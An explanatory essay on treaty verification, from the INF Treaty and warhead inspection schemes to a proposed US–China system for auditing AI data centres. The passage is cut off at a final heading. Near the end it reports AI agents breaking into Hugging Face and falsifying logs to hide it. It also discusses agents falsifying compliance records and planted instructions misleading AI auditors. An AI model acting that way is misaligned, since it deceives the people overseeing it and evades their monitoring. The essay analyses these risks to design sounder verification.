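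The treaty's commission for settling disputes met in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile. It also announced research into an American equivalent, and promised to stop both if Russia complied.

At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that its Mk-41 launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and their supporting infrastructure. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Another reason President Trump had given for leaving was that China was building such missiles and had never joined the treaty.

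American intelligence came close to meeting Nitze's standard. The government first suspected a violation about eight years before the missile was deployed and publicly accused Russia more than two years before deployment. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis said that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, though Coats later described the missiles as a direct threat to most of Europe. If Mattis was right, a violation too small to change the military balance still helped destroy the treaty, a danger that Nitze's standard leaves out.

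### Why detection was not enough

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later served in Reagan's Pentagon, argued in *After Detection* (1961) that the risk of discovery does not by itself deter a violator. The violator has to fear that its losses from the victim's reaction will exceed its gains from the violation, and democratic governments may find it politically hard to react. Crisis Magazine's *Verification Isn't the Issue* used his argument against the INF Treaty before it was signed.

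Ranger's best example is from the 1930s, when an Italian heavy cruiser put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion. The British measured it and found it at least 10% over the limit in a naval treaty. With the ship in their own dock, their evidence was about as good as an inspector could get. They considered a protest but let the matter drop because they wanted Italy's friendship and its signature on a new treaty.

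His other main example was a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated a treaty on missile defences. In 1987 he complained that the United States had done nothing about it except tell the Soviets that it was a violation. Two years later the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, a better outcome than he had expected. Continued pressure can therefore work on a government that wants better relations.

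Russia had less reason to fear the response to the 9M729 than the Soviet Union had with the SS-20. In 1979 NATO answered the SS-20 with a plan to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe, and the Soviets eventually gave up their own missiles to have these removed. In June 2019, before the INF Treaty ended, NATO said it had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. NATO had good reason to avoid an arms race, but Russia could conclude that it would keep its missile and face no comparable threat.

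In the deterrence condition p > G/(G + L), a slow response can reduce L, the loss from being caught, even if the eventual penalty is severe. Suppose a secret missile is worth 1 unit a year to the state that has it, and the penalty takes away 5 units. If the penalty comes one year after detection, the state ends up 4 units worse off. If it comes after six years, the time from the first American complaint to the end of the treaty, the state ends up 1 unit better off. L is then negative, so even certain detection will not deter the violation.

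A covert adversary in that position comes to behave like an open one. Russia apparently expected exposure to harm it, because it disguised its tests. Once exposed, however, it continued to deploy the missile and deny the violation. The denials did Russia little harm and made it harder for the United States to win support for a response. Coats believed that Russia had wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while Russia built its own force.

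A government can make its response more believable by preparing it in advance. In the 1930s Congress authorised new battleships on condition that another party to the naval treaty started building first. When one did, President Roosevelt had the ships built. The United States had no such plan for the INF Treaty. It had destroyed its last Pershing II missile in 1991, and a replacement would have had to start with research. Leaving the treaty was also a poor punishment, because it freed Russia to build as many of the banned missiles as it liked. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argued that the United States should leave a treaty only if doing so improved its own security.

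Even when detection fails to deter a violation, it gives the other side time to prepare. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker argued that violations were easier to expose, counter and reverse inside the INF Treaty than outside it, and that inspections were valuable for what each side learned about the other. After the 9M729 came to light, Congress authorised $58 million for defences against such missiles and for weapons to counter them. Preparation can also restore some deterrence. A state that cheats has more to lose from discovery if air defences would then make its banned missile much less useful, even if nobody punishes the violation. But the defender has to use the time, and the United States, which had its first suspicions in 2008, announced research into a missile of its own only in December 2017.

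Inspections no longer provide such warnings. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last treaty that gave the two countries the right to inspect each other's nuclear forces, so each must now monitor the other with its own satellites and intelligence services.

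## Warhead inspections with equipment neither side trusts

The INF Treaty limited missiles, and New START limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but neither covered warheads in storage. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to confirm, under an arms control agreement, that another state has dismantled its nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to determine whether a closed container holds a real warhead, because otherwise the host could dismantle fakes and keep the weapons.

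Warheads give off neutrons and gamma rays, which can pass through a container. This radiation depends on the amount and arrangement of the warhead's nuclear material, which every nuclear state keeps secret. In the 1989 Black Sea Experiment, the Soviet Union let independent American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its warheads. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the resulting publications probably contain the most precise public information about how a real nuclear weapon is built.

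The host therefore worries that a measuring device will reveal too much, and the inspector worries that it will accept a fake warhead. Both work for governments that have expert laboratories and would want to hide any cheating. Each government is thus a covert adversary of the other, in the sense used for the earlier cases.

### Certification and authentication

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz defines certification as how the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to use and will not reveal secrets. Authentication is how the inspector satisfies herself that the equipment gives correct results and that nobody has altered it to hide a violation. Authentication here covers the whole instrument, whereas the seismic stations authenticated only the data they sent. Both sides want equipment that performs only the agreed functions.

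Each side's precautions make the other side suspicious. Suppose the inspector brings her own detector. The host's technicians take it away overnight to look for a hidden transmitter, and in the morning she can't be sure they haven't added a switch that makes every object pass. If she takes the detector back to her hotel to check, the host can't be sure she hasn't added a transmitter. Buying one from a shop doesn't help, because whoever collects it could tamper with it. Brotz counts equipment as provided by whichever party last had sole control of it.

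The conflict continues after the measurement. The inspector would like to take the detector home and dismantle it, but the host will not let it leave because it may still contain secret data.

New START avoided most of this by measuring very little. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects contained no nuclear material. The host had eight hours to examine the equipment with the inspector present, and stored it between visits. The inspectors' own checks were mostly basic tests that the equipment worked, which would not reveal a switch that the host could turn on later. But a counter used only to confirm that nuclear material is absent can leak little sensitive information. Confirming that a warhead is real requires a much more revealing measurement.

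### From radiation to a green light

An information barrier is a measuring system that processes the secret data internally and displays only whether the object has passed. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype.

The detector would stand about a metre from the warhead. When a gamma ray strikes its sodium-iodide crystal, it produces a flash of light, which a photomultiplier turns into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the gamma ray's energy. A converter turns each height into a number, and the processor adds one to the count for that energy. After about 262,000 pulses, which take two to three minutes, the counts form a spectrum that depends on the object's isotopes, mass and shape. The host must keep this spectrum secret. The processor corrects the energy scale by finding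 a known gamma ray from thorium welding rods placed around the crystal. It then compares the spectrum with an agreed standard, and a light shows the result.

The standard can be a list of attributes, such as the presence of plutonium and a minimum mass. Neither side then has to handle a secret reference measurement, but the host can use the list to work out how to cheat, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. If the agreed minimum is 2 kg of plutonium and a real warhead contains 4 kg, the host can present half the plutonium and keep the rest.

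The alternative is a template, a measurement of a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, for example because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. A template can distinguish types of warhead and reveal missing material. However, it contains design secrets, and the parties have to store it between inspections.

### What the two initiatives built

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers in the Trilateral Initiative. According to Glaser and colleagues, the initiative confirmed only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within set limits. To support the initiative, American researchers built a more ambitious prototype that measured six attributes with gamma-ray and neutron detectors. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined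 them. The computers ran DOS and Windows on ordinary Intel processors, so a hidden function could have been almost anywhere.

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first between a nuclear-weapon state and a state without such weapons. They had a particular reason to prevent leaks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make a bomb. They exchanged roles for the exercises, so Norway played the nuclear-weapon state and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. After a first visit in December 2008, the inspectors followed the dismantlement of a single imaginary warhead at a mock-up facility in Norway in June 2009. The June exercise was also the first field test of the project's information barrier, using two jointly designed prototypes, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010).

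The project's first device detected cobalt-60, a safe substitute for the material in a weapon. A later one measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. It used a simple 8-bit processor, and the two countries published its circuit diagrams and software. They also tested the human side of inspections, running six exercises by 2015 for students from countries including Russia, Egypt and the United States, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

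The exercises were close to the cooperative case, since Britain and Norway are allies and neither was trying to pass off a fake warhead. They showed that two governments could design a barrier together and use it during a visit, but not that it could withstand a host with a weapons laboratory and a strong reason to cheat. Publishing the circuit diagrams also does not prove that the chip used in an inspection matches them.

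Kütt and Glaser conclude that after thirty years of research, no barrier had met both sides' requirements. The host must be willing to use the barrier on secret objects, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, perhaps after examining the equipment. Kütt and Glaser attribute the failure to a lack of trust in the electronics.

### Choosing between copies at random

If an inspector cannot take home the device that measured a warhead, she can take home an identical one that has never been near a warhead. Geelhood (2001) recommended choosing hardware at random for detailed inspection and testing duplicates in private. The host must not know in advance which copy the inspector will use and which she will dismantle.

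Suppose the host has been storing ten copies. On the day of the inspection, the inspector picks one to use and five to take home. If the host has altered one copy, there is a 10% chance that she uses it, a 50% chance that she takes it home and finds the alteration, and a 40% chance that she leaves it behind. Cheating is then worthwhile on average only if the host would gain more than five times as much from success as it would lose from exposure. If the host alters two copies, the chance of exposure rises to 78%, and the chance that she uses one without finding the other falls to 9%.

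The host can use the same method to protect its secrets. In the version that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies n copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. They give the probability that a malicious substitution goes undetected as

p = 2/[n(n − 1)].

For ten copies, the formula gives a 2.2% chance that both remaining copies are altered when the supplier has altered exactly two. That is the right figure if the two copies check each other and a false result requires both to agree. But one altered copy is enough to leak a secret, and if one of the ten is altered, it has a 20% chance of being among the two that remain. The inspecting side would have to supply 100 copies to reduce that chance to 2%.

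As with the sealed seismic packages, random selection works only if whoever takes a copy apart can tell whether it has been altered. Designers have therefore tried to build barriers from parts that a laboratory can check completely.

### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its full circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors, so a laboratory examining a 6502 can compare it with a known design.

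The processor's age provides a second kind of assurance, because a designer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor for an inspection device whose software nobody had yet written. The processor is also slow and has little memory, which leaves little room for hidden software. The device's whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

Kütt and Glaser tested whether such a simple machine could tell a genuine item from a fake. They used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium-137 added as the fake. The program groups the spectrum into 12 energy bands. For each band, it squares the difference between the measured count and the template's count, then divides by the template's count. It adds up the results to get a score. If the template has 400 counts in a band, a measurement of 420 adds 1 to the score and a measurement of 500 adds 25. In 150 measurements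 of each item, the scores of the genuine item and the fake were clearly separate.

The test showed that the old processor is powerful enough, but authenticating it would still take work. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so a chip labeled 6502 may be new. A modern factory could fit the whole circuit, plus millions of extra transistors, in the same area and put the result in an old package. Kütt and Glaser therefore planned to examine the chips with high-resolution X-rays or to confirm their age. The prototype also needed two new circuit cards to connect the detector, and the inspector would have to check those too. They still needed a way to store the secret template and were considering punched cards.

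### Comparing warheads without recording their design

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a measurement whose result would contain no secrets, so that the inspector could see all of it. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography and explained it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If each bag held 23 marbles and each bucket 412, Bob counts 435 in both. He learns that the bags held the same number of marbles, but he cannot work out what that number was because he does not know how many were already in the buckets.

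In their first version, presented in 2012, electronic detectors would count neutrons that had passed through the warhead. Each detector would start from a secret random number and return to zero after seven. A detector that starts at 5 and counts 4 neutrons would show 1, and someone who sees the 1 could not tell how many neutrons it counted.

The version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) does not need electronic detectors. The host fires neutrons through the object at an array of bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Before the inspector arrives, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring its total to an agreed number. The example below uses invented averages and an agreed total of 1,000.

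| Detector | Preload (secret) | Added by a real warhead (secret) | Total for a real warhead | Added by a fake | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| B | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 520 | 1,120 |
| C | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |

For a real warhead, the inspector counts about 1,000 bubbles in each detector, just as she would if the neutrons had passed through empty air into detectors with no preload. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32 through chance, so the fake's excess of 120 at detector B stands out.

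The variation must not reveal the design either. If the host could put exactly 600 bubbles in detector B, only the 400 from the measurement would vary, typically by 20. At detector A the variation would be about 26. After many measurements, the inspector could calculate the secret counts from the variation. The host therefore makes the preload with neutrons too, so that it varies randomly and the total varies by 32 at every detector.

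The host could still cheat by preparing a second set of detectors to suit the fake, with 480 bubbles at B instead of 600. To prevent this, the host must hand over both sets, and the inspector decides which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If she assigns them the opposite way from what the host planned, B shows 1,120 for the fake and 880 for the reference warhead. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round and a 1 in 32 chance in five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

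*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports the first physical test, which used blocks of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. With a total of about 1,200 bubbles in each of seven detectors, the genuine arrangement gave a flat result. Three of the four fakes were obvious. The fourth, with one steel block replaced by aluminium, was less clear, because a genuine object would give such an uneven result about 1.3% of the time.

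Philippe and colleagues also calculated a host's best chance of cheating undetected when it presents nine fakes and one reference warhead. If the measurement misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host has a 19% chance of escaping detection. By the deterrence formula, an 81% chance of detection is enough if the host would lose more from exposure than about a quarter of what it could gain by cheating. A mismatch can also reveal part of the design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

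### Objections from Sandia

That extra deterrent can also harm an honest host. In their review *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia warn that any result that is not flat reveals some of the preload. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors in the example would show 300, 600 and 450, and the inspector could subtract these from 1,000 to get the secret counts. A slightly misaligned warhead would produce an excess of counts on one side of each internal edge and a shortage on the other. Such errors could be too small to notice in one measurement but still add up over many.

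A false alarm therefore does more damage here than a red light on an information barrier, which reveals only the result. Cryptographers can repeat a failed test thousands of times with little effort. But each warhead measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, and Marleau and colleagues doubt that anyone could make many more than a few dozen per object.

They also point out that the comparison shows only that the objects are alike. If the host declares a hundred empty containers to be warheads, all hundred will match. The inspector needs at least one warhead she knows is real, and it has to be present at every inspection. Between inspections it stays with the host, under seals and cameras that have to withstand tampering by the host's laboratories.

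Marleau and colleagues were more positive about letting the inspector choose at the last minute which detectors to use on which object. The late choice makes cheating risky whatever the detectors measure, so it could also work with an ordinary information barrier.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at MIT protect the design with a filter instead of a preload. In Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the neutrons pass through both the warhead and a foil whose composition the inspector does not know. If the foil lets through 60% of the neutrons at some energy and the warhead 50%, she measures 30%. She can compare this with the result for a reference warhead behind the same foil, but she can't separate the foil's effect from the warhead's. She does learn that the warhead lets through at least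 30%, because the foil can't let through more than 100%.

Earlier versions of this method recorded the full neutron spectrum on digital equipment, which the host would have to trust. Kowitt and colleagues replaced that equipment with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. The circuit has no processor or software. Raw signals from the detector pass through only 15 of the parts.

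The circuit selects neutrons by their arrival time, because slower neutrons arrive later and have less energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that arrive about 56 microseconds after each pulse from the source. The circuit counts arrivals between 54 and 58 microseconds, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither uranium isotope absorbs strongly. The ratio of the first rate to the second falls with more uranium-235. The ratio was 0.372 for a foil of highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a plate of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference was six times the measurement error.

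A real host would choose a better fake. If its ratio differed from the genuine one by only a quarter as much, the same measurement would show a difference of 1.5 times the error, which an inspector could easily attribute to chance. She would have to measure for about 16 times as long to raise the difference to six times the error again. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested fakes with the wrong shape, and they leave open how to check the detector, its power supply and the neutron source. The source was also unstable, and count rates varied by more than 15% in one day, so the main result uses only the two steady days.

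They had no plutonium to test. One of them, Mital Zalavadia, was also lead author on *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026), which describes measurements of plutonium and uranium with the same portable neutron system but without the new circuit. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a zero-knowledge scheme in 2025, but it relies on deep learning, which would bring back the complex electronics that the MIT circuit avoids.

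*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that states commit to encrypted declarations about their warheads and prove that the totals respect a treaty limit without revealing operational details. The prototype combines hash functions, which make short fingerprints of data, so that neither side has to rely on the other's standard alone. The prototype has run only in simulation, and it cannot show that a declared object is a warhead.

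### Can anyone prove that nothing is hidden?

People who draw lessons from these projects often say that there is no accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. This claim rests on decades of failed attempts rather than a formal proof. Kowitt and colleagues make a narrower technical claim, citing a 2015 review of warhead verification by Jie Yan and Alexander Glaser. They write that current inspection methods cannot confirm that a chip with millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nanometres contains no undeclared logic.

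There are good reasons to believe this of modern chips. Their parts are usually too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, and researchers have hidden malicious changes by altering only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves the layout unchanged. Software is somewhat easier to check. Brotz notes that an inspector can compare a program bit by bit with a trusted copy. But someone must first establish that the trusted copy does only what the parties agreed, and he expects some doubt to remain.

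The claim is a strong argument against making both sides depend on a single complex device. It is weaker against circuits like MIT's, whose parts a laboratory can examine one by one, although Kowitt and colleagues accept that someone could still tamper with them. It also does not rule out inspections without such a proof, because each side has other ways to protect itself.

The host can limit leaks by keeping the barrier in a shielded room, allowing it to show only a red or green light, and never letting it leave the site. A hidden function can then leak at most one bit per inspection, and only by rejecting real warheads, which the host would notice.

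Limiting the output does not help the inspector, because the host needs only a single false green light to deceive her. But she can accept some risk of being deceived if the host's risk of exposure is large enough. Besides choosing between copies, she could mix in test objects that she knows are fake, an idea that Marleau and colleagues also raise. A barrier rigged to pass everything would pass those too, which would expose the rigging. To avoid this, the host would need a switch, and would have to operate it at the right moments without knowing which objects were tests.

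## A computing agreement between rival states

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development and check each other's data centres, each government would have the same two worries as in a warhead inspection. The other side might secretly break the rules, and its inspectors might steal what they came to check, in this case AI models and customers' data.

Official talks are far from such an agreement. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

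In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes how two rival states could monitor data centres that use today's AI chips. The overview is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes. Under the example agreement in the draft, states must register their AI systems, run only approved ones and never use them for purposes such as fraud. Cankaya wants evidence of every individual task, because a meter that measured only how much computing a site had done would not show whether an approved model was helping fraudsters.

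### How a check would work

Suppose a data centre in China answers a customer's question. The chips that process it belong to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips connected to the outside only by a monitored cable. A network tap on the cable copies the traffic and computes a hash of each batch. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. The hashes go to the American verifier. The question and answer stay with the Chinese operator, who also keeps a list of what each batch contained.

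Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into an auditing environment, a small set of computers on the same site whose only outside connections are a few controlled cables. These computers check whether the data match the hashes, whether repeating the recorded computation gives the recorded answer, and whether the rules allowed the task. If they find nothing wrong, the verifier learns only that the chosen records passed. The operator had to commit to every record before knowing which ones the verifier would choose, so it can't alter just those to pass.

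Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The operator must therefore record the type of chip, the exact version of the model, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes constantly during normal use. Cankaya has reproduced such results exactly in software for Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

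The system doesn't need any processor that both governments trust. The table shows which government relies on each part and how the other protects itself.

| Part | What it does | Who relies on it | The other side's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Turns traffic into hashes | The verifier | The operator recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic |
| Fibre splitter | Copies a light signal into a second fibre | Both | Both can examine it under a microscope |
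| Data diode | Lets signals through in one direction only | Both | Both can inspect it, and the operator watches for signals going the wrong way |
| Outgoing gateway | Re-sends each signal to strip out hidden messages | The operator | The verifier's device gets a copy of what the gateway sent and compares it |
| Auditing computers | Repeat the computation and judge it | Each party relies on its own, and a third party supplies another | No result leaves unless the computers agree |

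The gateway guards against a physical version of Simmons's subliminal channel. An American tap could send correct hashes but hide a message in their timing or in slight changes to the light. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at times the operator chooses. The tap also leaves out each hash's timestamp, since the last digits could carry a message, and both sides record when the hash arrives instead.

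The auditing computers have to repeat heavy AI work, so they need powerful chips, which neither side can fully check. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple device supervise each powerful chip. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the answer the operator recorded, so a rigged chip can't just repeat it. The device then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one itself.

Requiring the computers to agree protects secrets, but it also lets either side block a result. A guilty operator could make its computer disagree whenever the others found a violation, so a disagreement has to lead to an investigation. The verifier could also abuse the rule by making its computer fail whenever some secret fact about the model was true. Each failure would reveal one bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

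### Why guards and cameras

Cankaya makes the worst-case assumption that each government works with all of its companies and that both states are among the most capable cyber powers in the world. But both also want to keep the agreement, or at least to appear to, so Cankaya treats them as covert adversaries in Aumann and Lindell's sense, against whom security need not be perfect.

The verifier's job is much easier when the attacker needs to stay hidden, because such an attacker has to succeed every time, while one who doesn't mind discovery can fail and try again. Suppose a state has a method of hiding forbidden work that escapes notice on 99% of days. If the days are independent, the chance that the work goes unnoticed for a year is 0.99^365, or 2.6%.

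The assumption helps only if the checks are real, and a cable that bypasses the tap would defeat them, however many there are. The inspected party also owns the building that houses the tap. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build a tamper-proof tap that withstands a leading state, and warhead researchers have not found complex electronics that both sides accept, so people and sensors have to watch the equipment. They would continuously monitor who enters, which machines visitors touch, the cables, the perimeter, and any radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would examine the optical parts, the sensors and any seals at random. Seals and chip fingerprints would add protection, but the verifier would not depend on them alone.

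Guards can start work much sooner than chipmakers can deliver new chips, and they are affordable at large sites. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept monitoring that costs less than 10% of the hardware's price, and preferably less than 1%. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about ten people, who would cost $7.5 million over five years at an assumed $150,000 a year each. At a site with 100,000 chips worth $4 billion, even ten times as many guards would cost only 1.9% of the hardware's price. Keeping just two on duty would cost 19% at a site with 1,000 chips worth $40 million. The method therefore suits a few huge data centres better than many small ones.

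A dishonest operator could also try to get information past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes jamming and filters to keep such leaks below about a thousand bits per second, because stopping them completely is much harder. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same leak could carry nearly two million words of text a day. The limit would stop the theft of a large model but not the secret use of one to plan a cyberattack, so the verifier would still have to detect the computing itself.

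### How many records to check

For random checks, Cankaya uses the sampling formula from the first section and assumes that a check never misses a violation. Suppose China declares 200,000 AI chips and secretly uses 1% of their work, equal to the output of 2,000 chips, for forbidden purposes. If the verifier checks 300 records, the chance that at least one of them exposes the violation is

1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1%.

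By the deterrence formula, that is enough to deter China if it would lose more than a nineteenth of what it could gain. The table gives the chance for other numbers of checks.

| Records checked | 1% of the work is forbidden | 0.1% of the work is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The verifier can spread the checks over time. A hundred a day would add up to 3,000 in a month and catch a steady 0.1% with the same 95% probability.

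As Cankaya emphasises, the number of checks depends on the forbidden share of the work and not on the size of the data centre, but the danger depends on the amount of forbidden work. If the output of 2,000 chips is enough to do harm, that is 1% of the output of a fleet of 200,000 chips but only 0.1% of the output of a fleet of two million. The verifier needs 300 checks for the smaller fleet and 3,000 for the larger one.

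The verifier should also pick random chips at random times and make the operator account for what each was doing. Randomly sampling records of the data centre's traffic would almost never catch a training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and send out little more than one finished model, while answering customers produces constant traffic. Cankaya proposes something similar, comparing the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the time. Some of the research on this is still unpublished, and the comparison will be loose if honest data centres often leave chips idle.

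The verifier could also test what is in a chip's memory by asking for a random piece of data and timing the reply, much as a landmark does to locate a chip. A server can read its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds. If the verifier first fills the whole memory with random data, no room remains for a hidden model. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. Cankaya knows of nobody who has yet used reply times over a data-centre network to tell one server's memory from another's.

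### When a record does not match

A failed check doesn't show why it failed. The operator may have lied, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in a chip, or the auditing software may have made an error. Cankaya recognises that the checks stop deterring a cheat who can pass off every failure as a fault, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. When Russian air-sampling stations went silent in 2019, their operators blamed technical faults.

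Cankaya makes the operator responsible for keeping its records. An operator that can't produce the data behind a chosen hash fails the check, even if its disk failed. This rule is strict, but an honest operator can protect itself with backups. When the data exist but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more information, that ends with a finding of error or malice. The draft doesn't specify the steps, because choosing them is partly a political question.

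Repeating the audit would clear up errors made by the auditing computers, but not errors in the original computation, which would produce the same mismatch every time. The verifier can judge those by how often they occur. Suppose it makes 3,000 checks a day and tests have shown that one honest record in 10,000 fails. An honest operator would then have about nine failures a month. An operator that used 0.1% of its chips' work for forbidden purposes would have about 99, too many to blame believably on faults. If it used only 0.01%, which is the output of just 20 chips out of 200,000, it would have about 18. An honest operator would have that many in only about one month in 200, so even this would raise suspicion.

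This works only if both sides know the normal failure rate. A state that plans to cheat has a reason to make its equipment look unreliable during the trial period, so the verifier should also measure the rate on its own copies of the hardware. The two sides also need somewhere to take disputes and a reason to settle them, as the United States and the Soviet Union had at Votkinsk in 1990.

### Attacks rehearsed on copies and attacks by AI

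The calculation with 99% of days assumes that a cheat runs a fresh risk of being caught each day. A state with a good laboratory could reduce that risk by building a copy of the whole monitoring system and practising on it until an attack worked every time. Cankaya acknowledges this but replies that the attacker would have to defeat every layer at once. The attacker would have to make the American equipment send false hashes that passed every later audit, because the verifier would notice if the equipment were switched off and the hashes stopped.

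This is a good reply if the layers really differ. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a reliable method against each of three auditing computers. If the computers have nothing in common, its chance of finding one against all three is 12.5%. If they run the same program and the flaw is in that program, the chance is 50%. Cankaya therefore wants the computers to come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.

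The stored records also help, because the verifier can examine them again later with better software and may find cheating that the first audit missed. But late discovery deters a state only if a penalty would still hurt it then. A state that expects to build a decisive AI system within six months may not care what an audit finds after a year.

AI could also make attacks easier to develop. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. This shows that AI agents can break into a commercial website and conceal what they did, but it is weaker evidence that they could compromise a guarded network tap that runs no software. The auditing computers are more vulnerable because they have to run complicated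 programs. Some of those programs may be AI models that read the records for signs of forbidden use, and a cheat could plant instructions in the records to mislead them. Cankaya leaves open whether these models will improve as fast as the systems they inspect.

Cheaper attacks affect companies more than states. A leading state can already afford almost any attack, while a company may be honest partly because it can't. In the first section's example, a firm with only $1 million to lose was deterred by a 45% chance of detection when an attack cost $5 million. If AI cut that cost to $500,000, deterring the firm would take an 86% chance. The firm would fear exposure as much as before, but verification would now need the security meant for a covert adversary. A regulator who relies on attacks being expensive should therefore check whether they still are whenever AI improves.

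AI agents also complicate the assumption that an adversary fears exposure. An agent might falsify a data centre's records even if its government wanted to comply, and the government's fear of losing the agreement would not restrain the agent. The verifier would see only the false records. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, which could handle such a case. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that the two countries would first have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report.

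### Data centres that nobody declared

This monitoring applies only to sites that the verifier knows about. Iraq kept its bomb programme away from the IAEA's seals, and a state with enough spare chips could likewise keep some of its computing away from the network taps. Cankaya's design cannot find undeclared data centres, so the verifier needs other methods for that.

A computing agreement between rival states could start by counting chips. If China had two million AI chips and American estimates could be off by 2%, 40,000 chips could be missing without anyone being able to prove it. This error is like the "material unaccounted for" at a nuclear plant, except that nobody has kept complete records of chips from the beginning. The countries could count new chips more accurately by placing inspectors at the gates of chip factories, as was done at the Votkinsk missile factory, but this would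 not cover chips already sold.

The verifier could also look for the buildings. Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states use satellite images and intelligence to track one another's investment in chips and electricity. Large data centres are hard to hide from these methods, but small ones are easier. They deliberately and pessimistically assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If that proves right, a state could divide its 40,000 missing chips among 40 buildings.

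### A state that leaves openly

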